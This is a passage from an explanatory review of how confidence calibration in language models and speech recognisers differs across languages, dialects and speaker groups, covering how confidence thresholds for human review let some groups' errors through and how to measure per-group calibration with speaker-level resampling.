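The tests were not translations of each other, so Mariya does not attribute the difference to language. Dentistry was the largest subject in the English test and anatomy in the Arabic one, and about a fifth of the Arabic questions had more than four options. Jais also did worse on the Arabic test despite its extra training in Arabic, which suggests that the test may be harder. The greater overconfidence would then be another example of models being more overconfident on harder questions, rather than an effect of Arabic itself.

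Other work makes it likely that language plays some part. Mariya cites a 2022 study that found clear miscalibration in languages with little training data and in those most unlike English, and a 2025 study that found worse calibration outside English in several model families. A third study used a machine translation of the same Arabic test and found that most models were less accurate in Arabic, but it did not measure calibration error. Exam questions are normally in Modern Standard Arabic, so none of this shows how models treat someone who writes in Emirati or Moroccan Arabic.

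How an evaluator reads the scores can also create a difference between languages. Jais often answered Arabic questions with an Arabic letter instead of A, B, C or D, so Mariya added together the probabilities of each Arabic letter and its matching Latin letter. Counting only Latin letters would have missed about half the probability and changed the chosen answer for 35.4% of the questions. Accuracy and ECE were almost the same either way in this case, but an evaluator could not have known that in advance.

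Fitting a single temperature for each model and language removed most of the miscalibration, reducing ECE from 0.242–0.486 to 0.035–0.068. Qwen needed a higher temperature in Arabic than in English (10.9 against 8.7), so a developer who set it on the English test would probably have left the Arabic scores too high. Qwen's scores were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in Arabic than in English. Rescaling can't fix this because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

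### Good calibration on an Indian English task

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) reports the clearest result against the general expectation. The study tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that picks an answer from a fixed list and gives a probability for each option, but writes no text. Before the main tests, Ibrahim and Zaki registered a prediction that Jev's calibration would be worse on Indian English than on comparable tasks. It was much better, with an ECE of 0.063 against a median of 0.157 on seven other tasks with short texts. When Jev's confidence on the Indian English task was at least 0.9, it was right 92.2% of the time.

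The prediction was reasonable but wrong, which is a reason not to assume that dialect always makes calibration worse. The measured ECE is also about as low as could be expected on this test, because with only 266 items even a perfectly calibrated model would probably have an ECE of several points by chance.

However, the task was to recognise which feature of Indian English a text contained, and a model could do that well and still misunderstand what an Indian user wants. The task also had no standard English version. Ibrahim and Zaki compared it with tasks such as detecting humour, emotion and misinformation, which differ from it in much more than dialect. Jev's calibration varied widely between tasks. When judging empathy in conversations between people supporting each other, it gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9 and got only 38.3% of those right. With differences this large,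 a good result on one task is weak evidence about dialects in general.

The other 21 models in the study did worse on the Indian English task, all with an ECE of at least 0.181. Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 were the best calibrated overall, with median ECEs of 0.066 to 0.075, but their error on this task was more than twice that. At least seven of the 21 did worse on it than on their own median task, as Ibrahim and Zaki had expected Jev to do. The technical grammar in the task may explain this more than dialect does. The comparison with Jev also mixes two kinds of confidence, since the Claude models stated theirs in words and Jev's came from its probabilities.

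### When the correct answer is a biased label

All these calibration figures depend on a set of correct answers. Exam questions rarely pose a problem, but toxicity is a matter of judgement, and people who don't know a dialect may judge it badly. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) draws on a widely used collection of about 86,000 tweets, which annotators labelled without seeing the author's profile or the rest of the conversation. In data of this kind, markers of AAE correlate with toxic labels, and classifiers learn the association, so even a harmless greeting in AAE can set off a toxicity detector.

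Suppose a classifier gives 200 tweets in AAE a toxicity score of 0.40. Annotators labelled 80 of them toxic, but readers who know the dialect would call only 20 toxic. The score matches the labels exactly, so the classifier looks perfectly calibrated, but it overstates the true rate by 30 points:

$$\underbrace{0.40 - 0.10}_{\text{score} \,-\, \text{true rate}} = \underbrace{(0.40 - 0.40)}_{\text{score} \,-\, \text{label rate}} + \underbrace{(0.40 - 0.10)}_{\text{label rate} \,-\, \text{true rate}}$$

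A calibration test measures only the first term on the right. A fairer classifier that scored these tweets at 0.10 would look underconfident by 30 points, and recalibrating it to the labels would raise its scores to 0.40.

The 2021 experiments suggest that correcting the labels should come first. The researchers tried training methods that discourage a classifier from relying on dialect, and they tried filtering out the examples most likely to mislead it, but the resulting classifiers still flagged a disproportionate share of AAE tweets. They then used GPT-3 to translate tweets labeled toxic into the majority dialect, and changed the label if a classifier rated the translation harmless. This reduced the link between AAE and toxicity more than the other methods did, though it was only a demonstration with machine-made labels.

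Research on gender shows the same difficulty. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) tested six open models on sentences such as "The surgeon called the nurse and instructed [her/him] to prepare for surgery". They compared the probability of each pronoun with human judgements of which version was more biased, and counted a prediction as correct if it agreed with those judgements. A low ECE on this test means that a model's confidence matches human stereotypes about jobs, so it does not show that the model is fair.

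Sabir and colleagues also calculated ECE separately for male and female pronouns. On one set of sentences, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was 0.052 when it chose a male pronoun and 0.162 when it chose a female one. They propose averaging the two to measure gender disparity, but the average here is 0.107, which is almost the same as the overall ECE of 0.106 and hides the threefold difference. On a second set of sentences, ECE was higher for male pronouns (0.259) than for female ones (0.121). Which group a model appears to treat worse can therefore depend on the test sentences, and a dialect study that used only one set of questions would run the same risk.

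## How does uneven overconfidence weaken human review?

An organisation that can't check every output can set a confidence threshold and have people review only the outputs that score below it. Reviewers then miss any error the model made with high confidence. If the model is more overconfident for one group of speakers, more of that group's errors go unreviewed.

### What a threshold lets through

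Suppose a company transcribes calls in which speakers from group A say 8,000 words and speakers from group B say 2,000. A reviewer listens to every word that scores below the confidence threshold and corrects every error. The company accepts the other words unchecked.

| Group | Accepted words | Wrong | Reviewed words | Wrong | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,200 | 144 (2%) | 800 | 240 (30%) | 62.5% |
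| B | 1,700 | 170 (10%) | 300 | 120 (40%) | 41% |

Review lowers the error rate from 4.8% to 1.8% for group A and from 14.5% to 8.5% for group B. The gap narrows from 9.7 percentage points to 6.7, but the ratio of B's error rate to A's rises from 3.0 to 4.7. Group B supplied a fifth of the words but has more than half of the errors left after review (170 of 314).

The recogniser was less confident about B's speech, since it sent 15% of B's words to review and 10% of A's. But the error rate after review depends only on the words that nobody checks. If $r$ is the share of a group's words that the reviewer sees,

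$$\text{error after review} = (1-r) \times \text{error rate of accepted words}$$

For B this is 0.85 × 10%, or 8.5%. As in the clinic example, pooled calibration could hide the problem. If average confidence were 0.965 in both groups, the recogniser would look calibrated on the accepted words overall but be 6.5 points overconfident for B.

A higher threshold for B would help only as far as the scores rank B's errors below its correct words. To bring B's error rate down to 1.8%, the reviewer would have to find 134 of the 170 errors among B's accepted words. The reviewer would have to listen to 134 more words if the ranking were perfect, and about 1,340 more if the scores in this range were unrelated to which words were wrong.

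### When abstaining widens the gap

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that abstain when their confidence is below a threshold. If a person decides the remaining cases, this becomes review by threshold. The paper uses five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which models were known to learn misleading shortcuts. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may be the ones not yet diagnosed.

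Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups, such as patients with fluid but no device, and raised the threshold step by step. Average accuracy on the accepted cases rose in all five datasets. The group with the lowest initial accuracy did less well:

- On pairs of sentences, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half of all cases. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.
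- On bird photographs, X-rays and online comments, its accuracy rose slightly at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On photographs labelled by hair colour, its accuracy fell steadily. The more confident the model was about this group, the more often it was wrong.

The explanation lies in how many of a group's errors are confident ones. Jones and colleagues define a margin $m$, which is the model's confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong, on a scale where a fifty-fifty guess counts as zero. A threshold $\tau$ removes every case with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so the accuracy of the remaining cases is

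$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(m \ge \tau)}{P(m \ge \tau) + P(m \le -\tau)}$$

Confident errors have large negative margins, so they stay in. The worst-off groups had disproportionately many of them.

Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric distributions of margins that meet a condition on their shape, abstaining helps a group if the model is initially right at least half the time and hurts it otherwise. The normal distribution meets this condition. If a group's margins are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1 raises accuracy from 84% to 96%. If the mean is −0.25 instead, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%, because most of the cases the model still answers are confident errors.

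Even when abstaining helps every group, it can help the worst-off group least. To test for this, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. In the example above, the hypothetical classifier would accept about 135 of B's errors instead of 170, and 92% of B's accepted words would be right instead of 90%. The classifiers in the study also performed much worse for the worst-off group than their hypothetical counterparts.

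To match the reference at every threshold, a classifier has to meet at least this condition, provided that it is right more than half the time for every group:

$$\frac{f_{\text{worst}}(0)}{f_{\text{others}}(0)} \ge \frac{\text{error rate}_{\text{worst}}}{\text{error rate}_{\text{others}}}$$

Here $f(0)$ is the density of a group's margins at zero, where the model is least sure. To meet the condition, a worst-off group with three times the error rate needs at least three times the density of very uncertain cases. Classifiers rarely met the condition in simulations with normal curves. The invented recogniser has the same kind of shortfall, since B had three times A's error rate but only one and a half times A's share of words in review.

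Jones and colleagues also trained models to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. This made the groups' initial accuracy more equal, and abstaining then improved the worst-off group's accuracy at close to the reference rate. The method needs group labels during training, which developers often lack.

None of the data was speech. All five datasets contained known shortcuts, so the results may be worse than usual. A recogniser's tendency to write fluent standard phrases could act as a similar shortcut for dialect speakers, but nobody seems to have tested this. Some dialects may also be near the 50% line. Mansoor and colleagues found word error rates (WERs) of about 50% or more on Emirati Arabic, though WER also counts omitted words.

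### When a group gets too much review

A threshold can also burden a group by sending too many of its cases to review. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that models with confidence thresholds abstain most often on the smallest groups, because a model with few examples of a group is less confident about it. The same group can also be at risk from confident errors. In the invented example, group B had a larger share of its words sent to review and more errors that escaped review.

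*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines what extra review could mean for people under UK law. It uses two hypothetical cases, consumer credit and the risk of reoffending, and assumes a model that is calibrated over the whole population but not within demographic groups. The model gives a probability for one of two outcomes, and a case counts as uncertain if the entropy of the prediction is above a threshold. Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.72 bits, for example, every case with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8 counts as uncertain.

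The system can then withhold the prediction, so that a loan officer decides without it, or show it with a yellow warning flag. If the model withholds more predictions about one group, its members wait longer and depend more on which officer handles their application. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. They think the flag also carries legal risk but is easier to justify, because the officer still sees the prediction. It is uncertain whether the flag leads to better decisions, since people often follow a model's advice when it is wrong. Like a review threshold, a flag based on the model's own uncertainty also misses confident errors.

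### How people respond to confident wording

Most chatbot users can judge whether an answer needs checking only from its wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often confident wording accompanies a wrong answer and how often people trust that wording.

Researchers gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024, the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to express certainty or uncertainty in each answer. Proficient speakers of each language then rated GPT-4o's expressions as weak ("I think"), moderate ("it is most likely") or strong ("I am 100% sure"). Classifiers trained on these ratings labelled the Llama answers. The overconfidence rate is the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong.

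GPT-4o's rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, with the other languages in between. Its strong wording was somewhat informative in English, since GPT-4o was wrong on 19% of all questions but only 11% of those it answered in strong terms. Llama 3.1 70B in German was wrong about 66% of the time both overall and when it used strong wording, so strong wording did not indicate that an answer was more likely to be correct.

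For the human experiment, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak expressions in it. Each person saw 30 geography trivia questions in English and 30 in their other language, all chosen to be too hard to answer from their own knowledge. Participants saw only the opening of the model's answer, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

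Rathi and colleagues estimate how often a person would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. They call this estimate overreliance risk and calculate it by multiplying the rate at which people rely on strong wording by the overconfidence rate.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Overconfidence rate, GPT-4o | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
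| Overconfidence rate, Llama 3.1 70B | 35.6% | 42.8% | 66.4% | 53.1% |
| Overconfidence rate, Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 70B | 23.6% | 23.4% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

The risk was highest in Japanese for all three models. Strongly worded answers were wrong more often in Japanese than in English, and people also relied on them more. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, using weak expressions in 59% of its answers, but people also relied more on hedged answers, so the hedges did less to make them check. In French, people relied less on strongly worded answers, which offset the higher overconfidence of Llama 3.1 70B.

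The risk figures apply only to strongly worded answers, which made up 42% of GPT-4o's English answers. About 3.1% of all its English answers would therefore be strongly worded, wrong and trusted. The Japanese share would be higher only if more than about 27% of GPT-4o's Japanese answers were strongly worded. At most 41% were, because 59% used weak expressions, so either language could have the higher share. These estimates leave out hedged answers that were wrong but trusted, and they assume that people would rely on exam answers as much as they did on trivia answers.

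This is the most direct evidence that uneven overconfidence could mislead users, but it concerns languages rather than dialects. Someone who writes in African American English and gets an answer in standard English may see much the same wording as anyone else. The extra risk would then come mainly from answers that are less accurate but worded just as confidently.

### Highlighting low-confidence words

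Transcription software could use confidence scores to show an editor which words to check. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested whether this works. They ran nine recognisers, including Amazon's, Google's and Whisper, on 90 three-minute English recordings. For each transcript, they found the confidence threshold that best balanced precision (the share of flagged words that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong words that were flagged).

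Precision ranged from 41% to 55% and recall from 36% to 64%, so even the best thresholds missed about half the errors, and about half the flags were false alarms. In practice the results would be worse, because finding the best threshold requires a correct transcript. The best threshold also varied widely, averaging 0.55 for AssemblyAI, 0.94 for Google and 0.70 for Whisper, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between Whisper transcripts.

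Some of the recognisers were clearly overconfident. Google's had a mean confidence of 0.94 but a word error rate (WER) of 24%. Omitted words made up less than 2% of the aligned words over all nine systems, so they are unlikely to explain much of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Kuhn and colleagues then asked 36 native German speakers to correct three Whisper transcripts while the recording played, without replaying it. Each person corrected one transcript with no highlighting, one with about 4% of the words underlined, and one with 13% to 21% underlined. Their corrections reduced the WER by 47%, 48% and 45% respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. With the sparser underlining, people were more likely to change an error if it was highlighted, but they didn't correct more errors overall. Of the 16 people who commented on the highlighting, 10 called it irritating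 and 7 said they came to ignore it.

This is a problem for any remedy that relies on scores. Recalibrating a recogniser for each group would bring its scores closer to its actual accuracy, but if the scores rank errors poorly, an editor who checks only low-scoring words would still miss many of them. The results also suggest that reviewers don't fix every error they see. Suppose a person reads the invented transcripts in full and removes 47% of the errors, as people did without highlighting. The error rate would be 2.5% for A and 7.7% for B. For group B, that is better than the 8.5% left by a perfect reviewer who checks only low-scoring words, but it requires reading all 10,000 words instead of 1,100.

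The comparison may overstate how well human reviewers perform, because the volunteers were listening to their own language in good recordings. A reviewer who doesn't know group B's dialect might miss more errors or change words that were right. Kuhn and colleagues did not compare groups of speakers, so it is unknown whether highlighting works worse for some groups.

### Asking the speaker

A system can also ask the speaker about doubtful words. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built one that chooses its question according to the cause of the doubt. If the sound is poor, it asks the speaker to repeat the words or find a quieter room. If the sound is clear but the name, jargon or accent is unfamiliar to the recogniser, it asks for an explanation or a spelling.

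Confidence scores can't separate these causes or reveal omitted words, so Peng and colleagues trained small networks to find errors from the recogniser's internal activations. The networks found 58% of the errors caused by unfamiliar kinds of speech, compared with 24% for an entropy-based confidence score. But they found 70% of the wrong tokens in financial calls and only 48% in accented English, though the two collections differ in more than accent. A system like this could still miss more of an accented speaker's errors, just as a review threshold can.

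Overall, word errors fell by up to 31%, but no real speakers took part. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies and a speech synthesiser read them aloud, using the same clear voice throughout the main tests. A caller whose accent caused the first error will normally answer in that accent, so the real benefit could be smaller.

*Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) describes a system that interrupts people as they speak and asks them to repeat a few words. On meetings recorded with distant microphones, it removed 23% of the word errors when a synthetic voice supplied the repetitions, and 16% when the repetitions came from the speakers' own close microphones. The paper warns that people with under-represented accents may be interrupted more often, but it does not measure this.

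The opposite could happen too, because the system was trained to predict which errors would disappear in a cleaner recording. If a recogniser mishears an accent even in clean audio, repeating the words brings no gain by this standard, so the system would learn to leave the error alone.

### Consequences for speakers

Researchers have documented harm or a risk of harm from inaccurate transcripts in teaching, hiring, medicine and policing, but not from miscalibrated confidence. The closest evidence on miscalibration comes from two sources, neither of which followed real customers or users: the estimates by Rathi and colleagues, and the voice identification tests described earlier, where a shared threshold produced about ten times as many false matches for Indian accents as for US accents.

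In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) tested how subtitle errors affect how viewers judge a speaker. They took one-minute clips from talks by four South Asian men and used AI to give each man both an Indian and an American accent. Each of the 207 viewers heard only one accent, and saw one clip with accurate subtitles and one with errors. The flawed subtitles came from Google Meet, whose word error rate on these clips averaged 31%.

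| | Speaker rating, accurate subtitles | Speaker rating, flawed subtitles | Content rating, accurate subtitles | Content rating, flawed subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 | 4.21 | 3.87 |
| American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 | 4.26 | 3.80 |

Subtitle errors lowered the speaker's rating by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and the content's rating by slightly less. The reduction did not differ significantly between the accents, though the American voices may not have sounded fully American, which could have hidden a difference. The experiment also used the same flawed subtitles for both accents. A recogniser that makes more errors for one accent would lower its speakers' ratings more often. An earlier study of different speakers found no effect of subtitle errors on ratings, and Kadoma and colleagues attribute the different result to their tighter controls.

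Transcription errors can also distort software ratings. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we’re not meeting the criteria*, studied a system that gives mathematics tutors feedback on their teaching. Whisper transcribes each lesson, and a classifier flags "talk moves", such as asking a student to explain the reasoning behind an answer. Whisper's WER was 48% for Black tutors and 39% for white tutors on speech matched for age, sound quality and other features.

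| Share of remarks with a talk move | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 27.1% | 23.3% |
| Classifier, human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| Classifier, Whisper transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% |

The Black tutors used more of these good teaching techniques. The classifier detected this from human transcripts, but the difference almost disappeared when it used Whisper's transcripts. The sample was small, with 13 tutors in each group, and the difference in the experts' ratings fell just short of statistical significance. The tutoring organisation uses the feedback for coaching and not for formal evaluation, which limits the harm. The same errors would harm Black tutors more in a system that decided pay or contracts.

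A word that a speech recognizer leaves out has no confidence score, so no threshold would send it to a reviewer. Ezema and colleagues did not examine confidence scores, but they found that Whisper left out 13% of the Black tutors' words and 10% of the white tutors'. The difference remained when both groups said the same phrases (19% against 17%). Training Whisper further on equal amounts of Black and white tutors' speech reduced omissions and lowered the word error rate on the lessons used to test the classifier, from 44% to 35% for Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for white tutors. The classifier's accuracy then improved for Black tutors and did not change for white tutors.

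Employers use similar combinations of software. Allison Koenecke, who led the 2020 comparison of commercial recognisers, says in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* that many Fortune 100 companies use HireVue, which transcribes and scores job applicants' recorded answers. HireVue's chief science officer replied that its assessments judge candidates only on job-relevant skills. Kadoma and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found more transcription errors in video interviews for applicants with non-standard accents. Their own results suggest that managers would rate applicants lower if they watched these interviews with faulty subtitles. But nobody has shown how many applicants lose a job this way, or whether low confidence scores would have prompted anyone to check.

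Software now transcribes medical consultations and drafts notes for the patient's record. Axios reports that some hospitals have people double-check the transcripts. If reviewers compare the whole transcript with the recording, miscalibration matters little. If they check only passages with low confidence scores, errors with high scores would enter the record, and this would happen more often to patients whose speech the recogniser is overconfident about. The studies of nurses' and psychiatric patients' conversations described earlier found large differences in accuracy, but they did not examine which errors a reviewer would have seen.

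Police forces use speech recognition to search body-camera recordings and prepare transcripts for court. *FairLENS* (Wang, Cusick and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 recognisers on more than 300 hours of simulated police speech, such as incident reports and readings of suspects' rights. More than 2,300 native English speakers took part and reported their own sex, age, race and regional accent. Most of the researchers worked for Axon, which makes body cameras.

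Wang and colleagues scored fairness by the average distance between each group's word error rate and the recogniser's overall rate. On recordings of single speakers, the recognisers fell into two clusters, one significantly fairer than the other. Noise also harmed accuracy more for some groups than for others. The score ignores direction, so a group with unusually few errors counts against a recogniser as much as a group with unusually many. It is also based only on word errors, so a police force could use it to choose a recogniser with more equal accuracy, but not to find out which groups' misheard words would enter evidence unchecked.

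## How is calibration measured for each speaker group?

Measuring a recogniser's calibration for each speaker group requires recordings labelled by speaker and group, a reliable transcript of each recording, and the recogniser's confidence score for every word it output. The calculation is short, but comparing groups is harder because small groups look worse calibrated than large ones, and a few unusual speakers can skew the result for a whole dialect.

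### From recordings to a calibration gap

The evaluator chooses the groups and a minimum size for each before seeing any results, to avoid picking a split because it shows a large difference. People who know the dialect then write the reference transcripts. Software aligns each transcript with the recogniser's output using the fewest possible word edits. An output word counts as right if it matches the transcript and wrong if it is substituted or inserted. Several alignments can tie for the fewest edits, so the tie-breaking rule has to be the same for every group.

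Suppose a speaker of African American English (AAE) says "he be at the clinic on Mondays".

| Spoken | he | be | at | the | clinic | on | Mondays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | he | (nothing) | at | the | click | on | Mondays |
| Confidence | 0.97 | none | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Right? | yes | – | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The six output words have a mean confidence of 0.92 and five of them are right (83.3%), so the calibration gap is +8.7 points. In a real evaluation, this gap is calculated over thousands of words in each group.

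The evaluator sorts each group's words into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy on the vertical axis against its mean confidence on the horizontal axis. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, recommend publishing this curve for each group, with confidence intervals, because a single number leaves out too much. Reports should also include the signed gap between confidence and accuracy alongside the expected calibration error (ECE), because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

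The last step is to compare the errors that human review would leave. For a review threshold $\tau$, let $W(\tau)$ be the number of wrong words that score $\tau$ or more, $D$ the number of omitted words and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number of words spoken. If reviewers correct every word below the threshold and see nothing else,

$$\text{errors left}(\tau) = \frac{W(\tau) + D}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

With a threshold of 0.85, a reviewer would correct "click" but not restore "be", so one error in seven words would remain. Plotting the remaining error rate for each group over a range of thresholds shows differences that a measure of ranking ability, such as AUROC, can miss. In *meval*, a set of tools for comparing groups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) give an example from chest X-rays. Their model's AUROC did not differ significantly between racial groups, but at one shared threshold, the share of patients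 with abnormalities whom it wrongly cleared differed significantly.

### Words that have no score

Calibration figures leave out words the recogniser omits, because these have no confidence score. Ragni, Li and colleagues (2018) note in *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks* that omissions are especially common when a recogniser has little training data or the speech differs from that data. These conditions apply to many dialects.

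Omissions can improve the calibration figures. Suppose a recogniser writes 100 words for 100 spoken words, with an average confidence of 0.90, and gets 80 right. It is overconfident by 10 points. If it instead left out 10 of the 20 wrong words and its average confidence stayed the same, accuracy would rise to 80 out of 90, or 88.9%. Its overconfidence would fall to 1.1 points, but the word error rate (WER) would still be 20%.

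*AfriSwitch* (2026), a test of African speech that mixes languages, describes a 33-word Swahili utterance in which the speaker used the English phrase "plaster work" three times. The recogniser wrote a fluent Swahili sentence without the phrase and did not mark the gaps.

The simplest remedy is to report each group's omission rate next to its calibration gap. Ragni and colleagues also trained a network to predict where words were missing. *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence with Deletion Prediction* (2021) describes a model that estimates how many words are missing, as well as confidence in each word and in the whole utterance. Training it on all three tasks together improved its confidence scores.

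### Whose transcript counts as correct?

Professional transcribers disagree a good deal about how to transcribe AAE. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four human transcripts of the same 10 hours of interviews from the CORAAL collection. Scoring one human transcript against another gave a WER between 10% and 20%. The WER of the two recognisers tested varied by about 5 percentage points depending on which human transcript was used as the reference.

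The most common kind of difference they counted was whether to write down fillers, repetitions and false starts. AAE grammar came second. AAE uses an unchanged "be" for habitual actions, can leave out other forms of "to be", and can drop the -s from verbs such as "walks". Rev, a company that supplied two of the transcripts, tells its transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", two instructions that can conflict when the speaker uses AAE.

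Suppose someone says "she walk to work". If the recogniser writes "walk" and the transcriber writes "walks", a correct word counts as an error. If both write "walks", a real error counts as correct. If the recogniser's true accuracy is 88% and the transcriber "corrects" 3% of the words it got right, the measured accuracy falls to 85.4%, and a perfectly calibrated recogniser would seem overconfident by 2.6 points. If the transcriber turns "he a pastor" into "he is a pastor", the added "is" raises the WER but doesn't affect calibration, because it counts as an omission by the recogniser.

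Heuser and colleagues conclude that one reference transcript may not be enough. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) argues more broadly that WER assumes a correct transcript, which often follows the standard variety. It proposes that members of the speech community judge how serious the errors are. For calibration, an evaluator could have two people who know the dialect each transcribe the same sample under written rules, then calculate the calibration gap with each transcript. If the choice of transcript changes the gap by more than the difference between groups, the group difference could come from the transcripts.

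### Why small groups look worse calibrated

Even a perfectly calibrated recogniser will not get exactly 85% of a small sample right when its confidence is 0.85. ECE counts each chance deviation as a calibration error, whichever way it goes. For a bin of $n$ independent words with true accuracy $a$, the expected size of the deviation is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,a(1-a)}{\pi n}}$$

Small test sets inflate ECE. With ten bins of 50 words and an accuracy of 85%, a perfectly calibrated group has an expected ECE of about 0.04. With 5,000 words per bin, it is 0.004. A dialect with 500 test words would therefore look ten times worse than one with 50,000, even if the recogniser were perfectly calibrated for both. The signed gap does not have this bias because its chance deviations are as likely to be negative as positive, but it is still less precise for a small group.

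Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, show how comparing calibration between groups of different sizes can mislead. They trained a model to detect skin cancer on photographs that included about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. Calibration seemed worse for dark-skinned patients on several measures. When the researchers cut the light-skinned test set to the size of the other, the significant differences disappeared. A smaller sample also makes a real difference harder to detect, so they confirmed the bias with simulated data in which they knew the true calibration. The bias mattered most when the model was well calibrated, which makes it a particular problem when checking whether recalibration has worked.

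There are measures with less bias. One subtracts from each bin's squared error the amount that chance would be expected to add. With $n_m$ words in bin $B_m$ and $N$ in total,

$$\sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\left[\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{n_m-1}\right]$$

The square root of this sum is a debiased calibration error. If the sum is negative, researchers usually report zero. Petersen and colleagues combine this correction with a search for a suitable number of bins, and in their simulations this was less biased than ECE and the other measures they tried. Ricci Lara and colleagues found that calibration losses based on scoring rules, which resemble the one derived from Cllr in voice identification, also depended little on sample size.

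How an evaluator draws the bins usually matters less. *KAISEN* (2026) compared equal-width bins with bins holding equal numbers of cases for 1,248 group-level results from clinical risk models. Average ECE was 0.069 with equal-width bins and 0.076 with equal-count bins, and the groups ranked in nearly the same order. But the largest difference for a single group was 0.069, as large as the average ECE with equal-width bins.

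### Ten thousand words can be worth nine hundred

The formulas above assume that words are independent, but words from one speaker share a voice, an accent and usually a microphone. If a recogniser mishears one of a speaker's vowels, it may get dozens of words wrong for the same reason. For $N$ words from speakers who each contribute $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors in one speaker's words, the effective number of independent words is

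$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Twenty speakers with 500 words each give 10,000 words. If the correlation between words from the same speaker is 0.02, these are equivalent to about 911 independent words. At 85% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is then 2.3 points, compared with 0.7 if all 10,000 words were independent. Recording the same 20 people for longer hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent words can't exceed 1,000. Forty speakers with 250 words each would reduce the margin to 1.7 points without adding any transcription.

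Evaluators usually estimate such margins with the bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the test data, with replacement, and measuring how much the result varies. Many speech researchers draw single utterances, as Ginjala and colleagues did when comparing nine models and Mansoor and colleagues did for English dictation. The resulting intervals describe variation between recordings and are too narrow for conclusions about speakers.

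Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, measured how much too narrow confidence intervals are when the ordinary bootstrap treats related utterances as independent. They simulated blocks of 30 related utterances, such as those from one speaker. With a correlation of 0.4 within blocks, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference between two recognisers only 41.2% of the time. Resampling whole blocks raised this to 95.9%. On real recordings, resampling whole conversations made the interval about 1.5 times as wide, and in a collection of meetings, treating each speaker's part in a meeting as a block made it about twice as wide.

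To get a 95% interval for the calibration gap, the evaluator should resample whole speakers from each group, keep all their words, recalculate the gap, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If the utterances have no speaker labels, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes a way to infer which ones belong together. Resampling adds to the bias of ECE because each new sample has its own chance deviations on top of those in the original. For a perfectly calibrated group with an average ECE of 0.04, resampling raises the average to nearly 0.06.

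A fair comparison of expected calibration error (ECE) between groups needs samples of equal size. The evaluator repeatedly draws as many speakers from the larger group as the smaller one has, with the same number of words from each speaker, and averages the resulting ECE values. Matching only the number of words is not enough, since 10,000 words from 100 people contain more information than 10,000 words from 20.

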